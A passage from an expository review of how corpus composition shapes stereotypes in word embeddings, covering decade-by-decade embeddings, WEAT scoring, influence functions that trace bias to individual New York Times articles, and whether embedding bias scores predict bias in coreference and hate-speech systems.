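In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) used a separate embedding for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Other researchers had trained these on historical American text and Google Books with a balanced mix of genres. Garg and colleagues averaged the vectors of words such as *she* and *woman* to get one vector for women, did the same for men, and compared their distances to a list $N$ of occupations or adjectives:

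$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{w \in N} \left( \lVert w - v_{\text{men}} \rVert - \lVert w - v_{\text{women}} \rVert \right)$$

A negative score means the words are closer to men. Each score uses distances within one decade's embedding, so the embeddings don't need to be aligned.

The researchers checked the scores against the US census. In every decade, occupations with more women scored closer to women. This relationship stayed about the same, so a score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce that was about 12% women, whichever decade the embedding came from. The average score for occupations moved toward zero from the 1950s to the 1990s as more women entered these jobs.

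The adjectives associated with women changed too. *Hysterical* was among the five most strongly associated with women in 1920 but was no longer in the top hundred by 1990. Words about intelligence became more associated with women, especially after the 1960s, while words about appearance showed no clear trend. Garg and colleagues correlated the adjective scores of every pair of decades and found that the decades formed two groups, split between the 1960s and the 1970s. They connect this split with the women's movement.

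To measure ethnic stereotypes, they used twenty mostly Chinese surnames. The adjectives most associated with these names, relative to white surnames, included *barbaric*, *monstrous* and *cruel* in 1910 but *inhibited*, *passive* and *sensitive* in 1990. The surnames are far rarer than *she* and *he*, so the estimates are less certain. Vallebueno and colleagues, who later added error bars to this kind of measurement, found no significant trend in a score for anti-Asian bias.

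The mix of authors can change between decades even when the genres are balanced. If women wrote more of the books in the 1970s than in the 1950s, some of the shift in adjectives could come from that change. The results agree with census data, so they are unlikely to be mostly a product of which sources were included, but this comparison covers only occupations.

### What pooling decades does

In a single embedding trained on the whole century, each word's vector would lean toward its usage in the decades that supply most of its occurrences. The vector for *telegraph* would therefore reflect earlier usage than the vector for *computer*.

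A vector trained on text from all periods can misrepresent a word whose use changes while its frequency stays the same. Suppose *hysterical* was equally common in every decade, but its association with women faded steadily from strong to none. The pooled vector would show a medium association, which is roughly correct for the 1950s but wrong for the century's start and end. Contextual models don't automatically avoid this problem. Montanelli and Periti point out that researchers often average a word's contextual vectors for each period, and that the average mostly represents the word's most frequent sense.

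Gillani and Levy (2019), in *Simple dynamic word embeddings for mapping perceptions in the public sphere*, tried to train one model on all the decades while preserving the differences between them. Like the Reddit model, theirs gives each word a vector shared by the whole corpus and a set of adjustments, in this case one for each decade. Text from other decades can therefore help the model learn word meanings in a decade with little text. They trained the model on the Corpus of Historical American English and compared it with the separate decade embeddings that Garg and colleagues had used.

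In the pooled model, *internet* was a near neighbour of *computer* in 1910, and *Holocaust* was near *war* in the 1930s, before it became a common name for the genocide. The shared vectors were often ten to a hundred times as long as the decade-specific adjustments, so the adjustments had little effect. Gillani and Levy suggest that when a word rarely occurs in a decade, training has few chances to move its adjustment away from its random starting value. If that value happened to be small, the word's vector for that decade would be almost the same as the shared vector. The separate embeddings had no vector for *computer* until the 1960s, which is less convenient but more accurate.

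The pooled model followed women's changing share of the workforce reasonably well, except in the early decades. For Asian Americans, it matched neither the census nor the separate embeddings. The paper had originally reported a close match for both groups. Gillani and Levy later found that their code had joined the shared vector and the adjustment end to end instead of adding them, and had looked up the wrong words' vectors. They corrected the paper and explained why the faulty results could have looked sensible, partly because each comparison had only nine points, one per decade, so a match could easily arise by chance.

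Pooling should help more when text is scarce. Gillani and Levy also studied a month of American talk radio, with about four million words per day, compared with 22 million for a typical decade in the historical data. They measured how close words for refugees and immigrants were to adjectives for outsiders, such as *frightening* and *illegal*. Separate daily embeddings mostly showed no such association, while the pooled model showed one every day. Gillani and Levy find the pooled result more plausible because talk radio is largely conservative, but they had no independent measure to check it against. The shared vector may again have outweighed the daily adjustments, giving every day the same association.

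Using a single newspaper removes some of the doubt caused by changing sources. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* uses a separate word2vec embedding for each year of the *New York Times*. In 1986, the neighbours of terms for LGBTQ people included *promiscuity*, *polygamy* and *bestiality*. In 2015, they included *equality* and *couples*. The topics the newspaper covered had also changed, which could explain part of the difference. Comparing words within a single year avoids this problem. In 2015, *gay* was near *couples*, while *homosexual* was still near *premarital* and *bestiality*. An embedding trained on all the years together would make it hard to see that the two words had diverged in meaning.

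### Topic, register and community

Topic is what a text is about, and register is the style that suits its situation, such as formal or casual. A Wikipedia article and a tweet about the same football match differ in register, while encyclopedia articles about football and tax law differ in topic. Topic mainly affects the neighbours of content words, as with *clutch*. Register also affects pronouns, slang and spelling, because these can change while the subject stays the same.

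Comparing Wikipedia with Twitter doesn't isolate register, since the two also differ in topics, authors and dates. Selecting articles and tweets about the same events could come closer. If one embedding were trained on both, *bruh* would keep its Twitter neighbours because Wikipedia hardly uses it, but a word common in both could easily lose its casual use if most of its occurrences came from Wikipedia.

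Online communities allow a tighter comparison, because they can share a platform, a period and a broad topic. Enggaard, Lohse and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectograms*, compared about 577,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/Republican with 512,000 from r/Democrats, all from 2011 to 2022. They left out users who were fairly active in both. After training GloVe on each forum and aligning the embeddings, they subtracted a word's vector in one from its vector in the other. The result is a direction that represents the difference in use. Plotting other words along that direction, once for each forum, gives what they call a dialectogram. (The method has nothing to do with DialectGram, despite the name.)

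The plot for *republican* had *constructive* and *hopeful* at one end, from discussions of candidates in r/Republican, and *filth* and *treasonous* at the other, from r/Democrats. The way r/Democrats used *republican* most resembled the way r/Republican used *democrat*. Other words differed in emphasis more than in hostility. *Juvenile* was associated with *violent* and *arrest* in r/Republican and with *reform* and *bail* in r/Democrats, while *suppression* was about censorship in r/Republican and voting districts in r/Democrats. Since the forums are nearly equal in size, a joint embedding might not lean strongly toward either for most words, but it would still merge the insults and the praise into one vector for *republican*.

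Cosine distance alone was a poor guide to these differences because it tended to be large for rare words (its rank correlation with frequency was −0.51) and for words with several meanings. *Settlement* had one of the largest distances, even though both forums used it for an agreement and for an inhabited place, in different proportions. Enggaard and colleagues therefore devised a score that is high only when the words that often accompany a term in one forum are distinct from those that accompany it in the other. The words *biden*, *republican* and *liberal* scored near the top, and the score's rank correlation with frequency was only 0.16.

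Bianchi, Nicoli and colleagues (2021), in *SWEAT*, start with a chosen topic instead. Their test, an extension of WEAT, measures how much closer a list of topic words lies to positive words than to negative ones in each of two aligned embeddings, and then compares the two results. They applied it to Reddit posts from 2014, with lists of twelve words for each topic:

| Forums compared | Effect size for parenting | Effect size for capitalism |
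|---|---|---|
| ChildFree and BabyBumps | −1.29 | −0.69 |
| AnarchoCapitalism and Frugal | −0.64 | 1.31 |

Only the effects of −1.29 and 1.31 were statistically significant, as one would expect from forums that disagree about parenting or capitalism. The other two effects serve as a rough control, because they come from forums with no obvious disagreement over the topic. They were still half as large, so an effect of 0.6 or 0.7 from twelve words means little by itself.

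The researchers also compared two Italian newspapers over the same period of about fifteen months. Words connected with Silvio Berlusconi were more positive in *Il Giornale*, which he indirectly owned, than in the centre-left *La Repubblica* (effect size 1.33). News events can't easily explain this difference, because both newspapers covered the same ones.

### Separating group, period and topic

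Within a group of authors, a word's contexts are themselves a mixture of topics. Let $a_g(t|w)$ be the fraction of group $g$'s uses of word $w$ that come from topic $t$. The share of its neighbours that are the word $c$ is then

$$P_g(c|w) = \sum_t a_g(t|w)\, P_{g,t}(c|w)$$

Two groups can differ in how their uses of a word are spread across topics, or in how they use it within a topic. Embeddings trained on each group's text combine both differences.

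Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone uses *clutch* for a handbag in fashion posts and for a tense moment in sport posts. Fashion posts account for 80% of women's uses of the word and 20% of men's. If the two uses have perpendicular vectors of equal length, and each group's vector is the average of these weighted by frequency, the women's and men's vectors have a cosine of 0.47, even though women and men use the word identically within each topic. Sampling equal numbers of fashion and sport posts from each group would raise the cosine to 1.

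Differences in genre can also make comparisons between periods misleading. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Learning Data Sets* (Leavy, Meaney et al., 2020) compared 16,426 volumes of nineteenth-century fiction with *The Guardian* from 2009 to 2018. Feminine pronouns made up a smaller share of gendered pronouns in the newspaper than in the fiction. Novels about courtship and families mention more women than news about politics and sport, so this difference doesn't show that women have become less visible since Victorian times. Within *The Guardian*, where the source is held fixed, the share rose from 20% in 2009 to 30% in 2018.

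Several studies of writing style have similarly separated author gender from genre. Herring and Paolillo (2006), in *Gender and genre variation in weblogs*, balanced their sample by author gender and blog type, comparing personal diary entries with "filter" entries, which comment on material from elsewhere on the web. Regardless of the author's gender, diary entries had more of the features that earlier work had labelled female, and filter entries had more of those labelled male. *Gender/Genre* reports a stricter comparison of 193 legal memoranda by women and men in their first year of American law school. It found no difference between the women's and men's memoranda on a standard scale from personal, conversational prose to dense, informational prose.

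In *Gender Differences across Correlated Corpora*, Sabin, Goodwin and colleagues had the same people produce writing and speech in different genres. Researchers can therefore compare women with men within each genre and see how much each person's language changes between genres.

These studies suggest that genre accounts for much of what looks like gendered style. But they measured features such as pronouns, not word vectors, and two groups could write in the same style while associating a word with different things. The association survey is more relevant because it measures associations and gives everyone the same prompts. It shows a modest gender difference, much smaller than the difference between India and the United States. Differences between political communities remain sizeable even when the platform, period and broad topic are held fixed.

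None of these studies compares embeddings of women's and men's writing on matched topics. Reddit would be a good place to try it. A researcher could draw equal amounts of text from each forum by women and men who state their gender, then retrain the two embeddings, with random groups of users as a control. If the neighbours of *blush* still divided into smiles and lipstick, differences in which forums women and men use could not fully explain the division.

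## Which texts give word vectors their gender stereotypes

A stereotyped association may come from a recognisable subset of the corpus, such as a political party's forum, or from texts nobody would have thought to group together, such as a few hundred obituaries scattered through twenty years of a newspaper. Finding such texts requires a score for the stereotype and a way to estimate what that score would be without them.

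### How WEAT works

The usual score is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. Caliskan and colleagues adapted it in 2017 from a psychological test that times people's reactions to pairs of concepts. The version about science and the arts uses four lists of eight words:

- science: *science*, *technology*, *physics*, *chemistry*, *einstein*, *nasa*, *experiment*, *astronomy*
- arts: *poetry*, *art*, *shakespeare*, *dance*, *literature*, *novel*, *symphony*, *drama*
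- male: *male*, *man*, *boy*, *brother*, *he*, *him*, *his*, *son*
- female: *female*, *woman*, *girl*, *sister*, *she*, *her*, *hers*, *daughter*

Each science or arts word $c$ gets a number, its average cosine with the male words $A$ minus its average cosine with the female words $B$:

$$g(c) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(c,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(c,b)$$

The score is the average for the science words $S$ minus the average for the arts words $T$, divided by the standard deviation over all sixteen:

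$$\text{WEAT} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{s \in S}\, g(s) - \operatorname{mean}_{t \in T}\, g(t)}{\operatorname{sd}_{c \in S \cup T}\, g(c)}$$

Here is an invented example with two words in each target list:

| | Average cosine with male words | Average cosine with female words | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *physics* | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| *chemistry* | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| *poetry* | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
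| *dance* | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.08 |

The averages are 0.08 for science and −0.06 for the arts, a difference of 0.14. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of the four numbers, 0.084, gives a score of 1.67.

If all four values of $g$ were a tenth as large, the score would still be 1.67, because the standard deviation would shrink too. A high score therefore means the two lists separate cleanly, though the separation may be tiny. With eight words in each list, the score can't go above 1.94. The score is also relative, so it can be positive because science words lie near male words, because arts words lie near female words, or for both reasons.

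To test for significance, researchers repeatedly shuffle the sixteen target words into two new lists of eight and count how often the new lists are further apart in $g$ than the real ones. Lists this short can easily produce large scores by chance. If the words' values of $g$ varied independently and had nothing to do with science or art, the score would have a standard deviation of 0.5 and would fall above 1 or below −1 in about one test in 25.

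### Scores from different corpora

Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, ran five such tests on vectors from four corpora. They used existing vectors for Google News, 400 million tweets, and biomedical articles from PubMed (in two versions, with context windows of 2 and 30 words). They trained their own on GAP, a small collection of Wikipedia passages with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. Positive scores match the stereotype (men with careers, women with family), and asterisks mark the significant ones.

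| | Google News | Twitter | PubMed, window 2 | PubMed, window 30 | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career or family | 1.37* | 1.31* | −0.42 | 0.67 | 1.44* |
| Maths or arts | 1.02* | 0.65 | −1.40 | −1.20 | 1.04 |
| Science or arts | 1.25* | 0.74 | −0.98 | −0.37 | 0.71 |
| Intelligence or appearance | 0.98* | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.36 | −0.64 |
| Strength or weakness | 0.89* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.72* | 0.77* |

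Word vectors trained on news show stereotypical gender associations on every test. Chaloner and Maldonado point out that women hold only about a third of full-time jobs in journalism and that coverage of women focuses more on family and appearance. Either could contribute to the bias, but the test scores can't separate their effects.

They conclude that the PubMed vectors have the least gender bias, but this is doubtful because their significance test detects only associations in the expected direction. In biomedical text, maths words lie closer to female words than arts words do. The maths score of −1.40 is as far from zero as the career score in news, and its p-value of 0.9996 means that nearly every shuffle scored higher, so it would have been highly significant in a test in the other direction.

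That is probably weak evidence of how biomedical researchers see women and maths. In their articles, *novel* nearly always means "new", while *addition* and *numbers* rarely refer to arithmetic. Because the test words have different meanings in this corpus, the same lists no longer test the same stereotype. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, found a similar problem on Reddit. The eight maths words had consistent gender scores in vectors trained on r/AskScience, but often not in vectors trained on r/AskHistorians.

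Training settings also affect the scores. Widening the context window from 2 words to 30 raises PubMed's career score from −0.42 to 0.67 on the same text. This change is larger than the difference between news and Twitter on any of the five tests.

GAP has the opposite problem, too few words. Its vocabulary of 7,400 words lacks 39 of the 50 words about intelligence and appearance, and includes only two from the maths list. The career and family lists are nearly complete, and on those GAP has the highest score of all, even though it has equal numbers of *he* and *she*. The result is noisy because the corpus is so small, but it makes sense, since balancing the pronouns does not balance the words around them.

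Rozado (2019), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, tried to avoid relying on short word lists. He took 3,623 words that other researchers had labelled positive or negative and checked whether each lay toward the male or female end of a gender axis, the direction from words like *man* to words like *woman*. He did this in seven widely used embeddings, trained on news, Wikipedia, Twitter and web pages.

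Most of the seven embeddings Rozado examined placed positive words toward the female end. Only the GloVe model trained on Twitter had no overall lean. Across all the social groups in the study, results from different embeddings had an average correlation of 0.77, so quite different corpora seem to carry many of the same associations. Some of that agreement is weaker evidence, because three of the seven embeddings were trained on web pages from the same source.

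The Twitter result may be due to the quality of the vectors rather than the way people write on Twitter. That embedding has 200 dimensions, while the others have 300, and it scored 50% on analogy questions about meaning, compared with at least 75% for the others. Weaker vectors may capture associations less well.

Rozado also argues that concern about bias against women in embeddings is perhaps overstated, because *janitor*, *beggar* and *murderer* lie closer to male words, just as *programmer* and *engineer* do. This is a fair objection to the claim that the vectors favour men in general. It doesn't refute the narrower claim about science and careers, since a stereotype can be flattering and still link women to the home.

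His screening also shows that a short word list can miss gender bias. The 50 pleasant and unpleasant words that WEAT uses did not lean toward either gender on the main gender axis, but most of the other sixteen lexicons he tried did.

### Tracing a score to single articles

Comparisons between corpora can't say which texts are responsible. Brunet and colleagues worked from the other end, with single documents. They define the differential bias of a document $p$ as the score with the document in the corpus minus the score without it:

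$$\Delta_p B = B(w) - B(w_{-p})$$

Here $w$ is the embedding of the whole corpus and $w_{-p}$ is the embedding of everything except $p$. A document with a positive value raises the score.

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to delete it and retrain, but the main corpus contains 1.4 million *New York Times* articles. Even with unlimited computing power, one retraining per article would reveal little, because retraining noise gives the science and arts score a standard deviation of 0.12, about a tenth of its average of 1.14, while the most influential single article changes the score by roughly half a percent.

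So they used influence functions, a technique from statistics, to estimate the result of retraining. Training ends where the error is lowest, like a ball at rest at the bottom of a bowl. Deleting a document changes the shape of the bowl slightly. The slope at the ball's old position gives the direction it will roll, and the bowl's curvature gives the distance.

For GloVe this calculation is normally hopeless. The *Times* embedding has about 86 million adjustable numbers, so a full description of the curvature would be a table with 86 million rows and as many columns. Brunet and colleagues made it manageable by holding the context vectors $\tilde{w}_j$ and the constants fixed. Each word's vector can then be updated without reference to the others:

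$$w_i' \approx w_i - A_i^{-1}\left( s_i(X') - s_i(X) \right), \qquad A_i = \sum_j f(X_{ij})\, \tilde{w}_j \tilde{w}_j^{\top}$$

$X$ and $X'$ are the co-occurrence counts with and without the document, $s_i$ is the slope of GloVe's error for word $i$, and $f$ is GloVe's weight for each pair. The curvature $A_i$ is now a table of only 200 by 200 numbers for each word. The whole procedure goes like this:

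1. Train GloVe once on the full corpus.
2. Take a document and subtract its co-occurrence counts.
3. Update the vectors of any test words that occur in the document, and leave all others alone.
4. Recompute WEAT and record the difference.
5. Put the counts back and move on to the next document.

To check the estimates, the researchers deleted whole sets of documents and retrained the word vectors five times for each set. Some sets contained the documents that the method had identified as raising or lowering the score most, and others were random. The researchers used the *Times* and the much smaller Simple English Wikipedia. They also tested a harmless association, whether musical instruments were more closely associated with pleasant words than weapons were.

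The predicted and actual scores agreed closely, with an $r^2$ of at least 0.985 for both tests on both corpora. That figure covers only the targeted sets, whose effects range from large decreases to large increases, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The method also underestimated the change when a score reversed. Still, 38 of the 40 targeted sets changed the score significantly, compared with 2 of the 36 random sets, about as many as chance would produce.

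Deleting 1,000 *Times* articles, or 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the science and arts score, so that science words became more female than arts words. Brunet and colleagues chose articles for their effect on GloVe, but deleting them also changed the word2vec score. Removing the 10,000 articles that raised the GloVe score most, under 1% of the corpus, lowered the word2vec score from 1.35 to 0.11.

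On Simple English Wikipedia, which has 29,344 articles, they compared their method with a cheaper one that computes WEAT directly from the table of PMI values and looks for the articles that change it most:

| Articles deleted | Change in score, chosen by PMI | Change in score, chosen by influence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | −50% | −147% |
| 300 | −67% | −187% |

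(A change of more than −100% means that the score reversed.)

### What the influential articles contain

Removing ten thousand random articles from the *Times* has no visible effect on the score, while removing one thousand chosen ones reverses it. A subset's size is therefore a poor guide to its influence on a stereotype. For example, a small science section might contribute most of the science and arts score, even if a much larger sports section contributes almost nothing.

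Many of the articles that raised the score are unsurprising, such as obituaries of male astronomers and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all men. The articles that lowered it included interviews with women scientists and a piece on the glass ceiling in astronomy.

The article that lowered the score most was about the risks of hormone therapy, and several others with the largest lowering effects reported on oestrogen. These articles don't challenge a stereotype in the ordinary sense, but they presumably lower the score because they repeatedly mention women alongside scientific language. One article that raised the score was an events guide that mentioned a women-in-science group.

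Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words, only related ones. For instance, an article that often puts *he* near *telescope* brings *he* closer to *astronomy*, because *astronomy* occurs near *telescope* in other articles. A search for sentences that mention both men and science would therefore miss some of the articles that contribute to the stereotype.

In *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*, Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2022) extended influence functions to cases where the model's training objective differs from the score under study. They then traced the WEAT scores of skip-gram embeddings to sentences from Wikipedia. Two of the most influential sentences for the race score were definitions of Jewish self-hatred and Islamophobia, which contain none of the test's names. African-American names had an average cosine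 of 0.12 with religious words, compared with 0.06 for European-American names, so sentences that put religion near *hatred* also affected the names.

Their examples also show that the score depends on the words in its lists, regardless of what a sentence is about. *Vacation* is on WEAT's list of pleasant words, so a sentence about Barack Obama coming back from vacation lowered the race score, and one about the video-game characters Mario and Peach going on vacation raised it. A sentence about male musicians lowered the score for linking men with careers by moving male words toward music, without linking women with careers.

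In principle, adding up the differential bias of all the articles in a section, or by one group of authors, gives that subset's contribution to the score. Brunet and colleagues suggest analyses of this kind and report that the effects of single documents are nearly additive. But the approximation holds only for small deletions, so it cannot be used to predict the score if half the corpus were removed.

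*Tracing Bias to Its Sources*, a study of 39 South African news outlets, gives each outlet a vector based on its language in articles about COVID-19 vaccination and measures how close that vector is to racial stereotype words. Business and finance outlets were closest to stereotypes of White people, while community newspapers and government media were among those closest to stereotypes of Black people. Because the stereotypes are partly about wealth, part of this pattern may just reflect that business papers write about money. The study shows which outlets use such language, but not how much each one shifts the vectors of a joint embedding.

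### Rare words move the score most

Many of the most influential *Times* articles were about astronomy or contained the word *hers*. Brunet and colleagues noticed that *astronomy* is the rarest word on the science list and *hers* the rarest on the female list. Across the test words, they found that the logarithm of a word's frequency correlated with how much the deletions shifted its position ($r^2 = 0.828$).

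In the update formula, the sum $A_i$ is small for a rare word, so the same change in slope moves its vector much further. GloVe-V's error bars contain the inverse of this sum, so the words with the most uncertain vectors are also the easiest to move.

WEAT gives every word on a list the same weight, so a tiny part of the corpus can strongly affect the score if it supplies a large share of the occurrences of one or two rare test words. In a made-up example, *her* occurs two million times in a corpus and *hers* five thousand times, and a group of articles contains each word 500 times. The group supplies 0.025% of the occurrences of *her* and 10% of those of *hers*, but each word counts for an eighth of the female list.

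Moving a single word can change the score a lot. In the small example with *physics* and *dance*, moving *chemistry* from 0.06 to −0.10 would cut the score from 1.67 to 0.67, even if the other three words stayed where they were. In a list of eight words, each word has a quarter of that weight, but a few well-chosen articles can move two or three words.

It is unclear how much of the reversal comes from the vectors and how much from the test. The deletions also affected word2vec, although the articles had been chosen for another method. This is good evidence that the deletions changed what can be learned about the test words from the corpus. Brunet and colleagues also checked a second measure, which places the science and arts words on a gender axis, and they again moved in the expected directions. But the axis was built from the same male and female words, so the second measure was barely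 independent of the first.

A stricter check would choose the articles with one set of words and score the result with another, such as *biology* and *telescope* for science and *uncle* and *aunt* for gender. If the new score fell as far as the old one, the deletions would have weakened the association between men and science generally, whereas a score that barely moved would mean they had mostly shifted the vectors for *astronomy*, *hers* and a few other words. Brunet and colleagues do not report such a test. Their embeddings did equally well on analogies before and after the deletions, but that doesn't show which happened, because removing less than 1% of the text would hardly affect analogy scores.

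The rare-word result makes it likely that WEAT exaggerates how far the stereotype as a whole had changed.

### How reliable the scores are

Du and colleagues examined how much gender scores depend on choices that should not matter. For each combination of three corpora and two methods, GloVe and skip-gram, they trained 32 embeddings that differed only in their random seed. They then scored words for gender using 23 word pairs such as *father* and *mother*.

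Retraining noise was modest for most words. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs, most scored above 0.6. Poor agreement was very rare, though about ten times as common in the full vocabulary as among the 10,000 most frequent words. Singular pairs, such as *boy* and *girl*, gave more consistent scores than plural pairs.

The choice of formula mattered more. Du and colleagues compared the difference in cosines that WEAT uses with two alternatives. One measures how far a word's vector extends along the line between the two words of a pair, without first scaling the vector to a standard length. The other counts how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male or female. The three formulas generally agreed poorly on how a given word scored across the different pairs. Their scores still correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.92, so the formulas probably differ less in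 which words they score as male than in how strongly those words lean, or with which pair.

The embedding method explained 43% of the variation in how well the formulas agreed, while the corpus explained under 3%. These figures concern the reliability of the scores, not their size, so they don't show that the corpus has little effect on stereotypes. They do suggest caution in comparing results such as those from Google News and GAP, where both the method and the text differ.

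Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object to how WEAT averages each word's cosines before computing anything else. A word whose cosines all agree can therefore contribute the same number to the score as a word whose cosines vary widely. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak instead kept every cosine separate, added neutral words for comparison, and estimated an interval for each group of words.

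The intervals were wide. For *muslim*, the closest attributes tended to be stereotypes of Muslims. For *priest*, however, they were ordinary words for human traits, and the stereotypes showed no clear pattern. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak conclude that the short lists in common use rarely give strong reason to claim systematic bias.

This warning goes a little too far for gender and work. Averages can still differ when individual pairs vary a great deal, and Garg and colleagues' occupation scores followed the census over most of a century, which would not happen by chance. But the warning is sound for a single score from a single embedding, and longer lists would help.

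The results also depend on which words are on the lists. *Anchoring race* (2026) compares ways to build a race axis, similar to Rozado's gender axis, from lists of people's names. Sub-Saharan African and European names gave the most stable axes and the closest match to human ratings. American names, the kind that Caliskan and colleagues used, carried over less well from one embedding to another.

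## Whether skewed word vectors change the behaviour of downstream systems

Skewed vectors affect people only through a downstream system, an application that takes the vectors as input. When researchers alter an embedding and then test the application, the results vary by task. Moving *physician* toward *he* changes how a program interprets pronouns, but comparable changes have had little consistent effect on hate-speech detection. Hardly anyone has tested whether the mix of regions, authors or periods in a corpus changes what an application does.

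### From corpus to user

A sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, is a typical example. ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying* lists customer feedback, social media monitoring and automatic stock trading among its uses. Building one takes four steps:

1. Someone trains an embedding on a large corpus, often years earlier and for no particular application.
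2. A developer downloads the vectors and collects task data, such as a few thousand reviews that people have labelled positive or negative.
3. A training program fits a classifier to the labelled reviews, using the vectors of the words in each review as input.
4. Users submit new reviews, and the classifier scores them.

The simplest classifier averages the vectors in a review and takes the dot product with a list of learned weights, $\beta$. Each word $w$ then contributes $\beta \cdot v_w$, divided by the length of the review. If a joint vector is roughly the weighted average of its subset vectors, as the theorem of Arora and colleagues suggests, the lean of the corpus carries straight through:

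$$\beta \cdot v_w \approx \sum_k a_k(w)\, \beta \cdot v_k(w)$$

*Five sources of bias in natural language processing* (Hovy and Prabhumoye, 2021) gives the example of a "sick performance", which is praise from a teenager but disgust from an octogenarian. Suppose a sentiment classifier would score the younger use +1 and the older use −1, and the younger use makes up a tenth of the occurrences of *sick* in the training corpus. If the word has one vector that averages the two uses by frequency, the classifier scores it −0.8 and labels the teenager's praise as negative.

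Training sets the downstream system's weights to fit the labelled reviews. If many of those reviews use *sick* as praise, training will favour weights that score it positively. If the vectors are frozen (left unchanged by task training), those weights will also tend to raise the scores of *ill* and *feverish*, whose vectors lie near that of *sick*. If training can also adjust the vectors, it can move *sick* without moving its neighbours. But words that don't occur in the task data keep the vectors they got from the corpus.

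### Lower accuracy and stereotyped decisions

A system can be less accurate for people whose usage was rare in its training text, even if it encodes no stereotype about them. Hovy and Prabhumoye cite two studies from 2015 in which programs that label words by part of speech were significantly less accurate for people under 35 and for ethnic minorities.

Stereotyped decisions are a different harm from lower accuracy. Turkish *o* can mean either "he" or "she", but a translation program may choose "he" when the sentence is about a doctor and "she" when it is about a nurse. A hate-speech detector that flags harmless tweets in African-American English causes both harms, because it is less accurate for the people who write them and treats their dialect as hostile.

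Neither harm is proof that the embedding is at fault, because bias can enter a system in several places. Hovy and Prabhumoye distinguish five:

| Where bias enters | Example |
|---|---|
| Choice of data | Old newswire, written mostly by a small and similar group of people |
| Labels | Annotators who mistake banter in an unfamiliar dialect for hate speech |
| Input representations | Word vectors that link *woman* with *homemaker* |
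| Models | A classifier that treats the author's gender as a clue because all the positive training examples came from women |
| Research design | Methods that researchers develop and test mainly on English |

Corpus composition belongs in two of these rows because it begins as a choice of data and reaches the application as an input representation. The word-labelling programs also learned from labelled newswire, so their lower accuracy for younger people may have come from the task data, in which case better vectors would not have fixed it. To isolate the effect of the vectors, an experiment has to change only the embedding.

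### Bias scores and application bias

By 2020, research on bias in embeddings had mostly not tested whether a less biased embedding makes a less biased application. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues wrote in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) that they knew of no study confirming that it does, although a survey had found that a third of papers on bias in language technology were about embeddings.

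They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings, measured their bias with WEAT, and made each embedding more or less stereotyped in two ways. The first was to delete sentences from the corpus before training, up to 5% of the text. To weaken a stereotype, they removed some sentences that matched it, such as one about a woman who was a talented housekeeper. To strengthen it, they removed some that went against it, such as the same sentence about a man. The second was Attract-Repel, an algorithm that adjusts finished vectors. It can move *she* away from *housekeeper* and toward *analyst*, or do the reverse.

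The first method is a change in corpus composition, though it sorts sentences by what they say and not by who wrote them.

After each change, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues retrained the application with the new vectors frozen. One application was coreference resolution, which works out which words in a text refer to the same person. They tested it on WinoBias, which contains pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun. In one pair, a physician hires a secretary because *he* or *she* has too many clients. An unbiased program should do equally well on both sentences.

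The other application was hate-speech detection on Twitter. Precision is the fraction of flagged tweets that are hateful, so low precision for a group means the detector removes harmless tweets. Recall is the fraction of hateful tweets that the detector flags, so low recall means it lets abuse through. For English, the researchers labelled ten thousand test tweets by hand and compared tweets aimed at men with tweets aimed at women. For Spanish, they looked at hate speech against women and against migrants.

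| Task | Correlation between WEAT and application bias |
|---|---|
| English coreference | Moderate and positive with word2vec, none with fastText |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | Never positive, and moderately negative for precision with fastText |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Positive only for recall with fastText and an altered corpus |

The researchers think the one positive result for migrants is probably noise. The second row does not show that the recall results conflict. The correlation for recall was moderately positive when the researchers adjusted finished vectors and moderately negative when they deleted sentences. When they deleted sentences, a lower WEAT score therefore tended to go with more bias in the detector.

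With unmodified fastText vectors, the English detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, but with unmodified word2vec vectors it was 4 points lower. Both embeddings came from Twitter text, so one cannot predict even the direction of this gap from the corpus alone.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that engineers should test applications directly rather than use WEAT to measure progress, though they still consider it a good descriptive tool for social scientists. *Thesis Distillation* (2023) found that all 15 static embeddings it examined linked profanity with marginalised groups. The strength of the link correlated with how often those groups experience hate online, but the comparison covered only women, LGBTQ people and non-white ethnicities. Such a score may describe the texts well and still provide little information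 about a detector's mistakes.

### The same experiment with matching words

The negative result may be due to a mismatch between the word lists and the applications. WEAT's lists are used to test whether maths or science words are closer to words for men, while WinoBias is about jobs, and hate speech has little to do with either. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English part of the study with word lists taken from the application's own test data.

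For coreference, they used the stereotypically male and female jobs in WinoBias and the pronouns *he*, *him*, *she* and *her*. For hate speech, they used PMI to find the words most typical of hateful tweets, of harmless tweets and of each group, dropped words that appeared in fewer than ten tweets, and chose from the rest by hand. They added a dialect comparison between tweets that a language model classified as white-sounding and tweets it classified as African-American-sounding.

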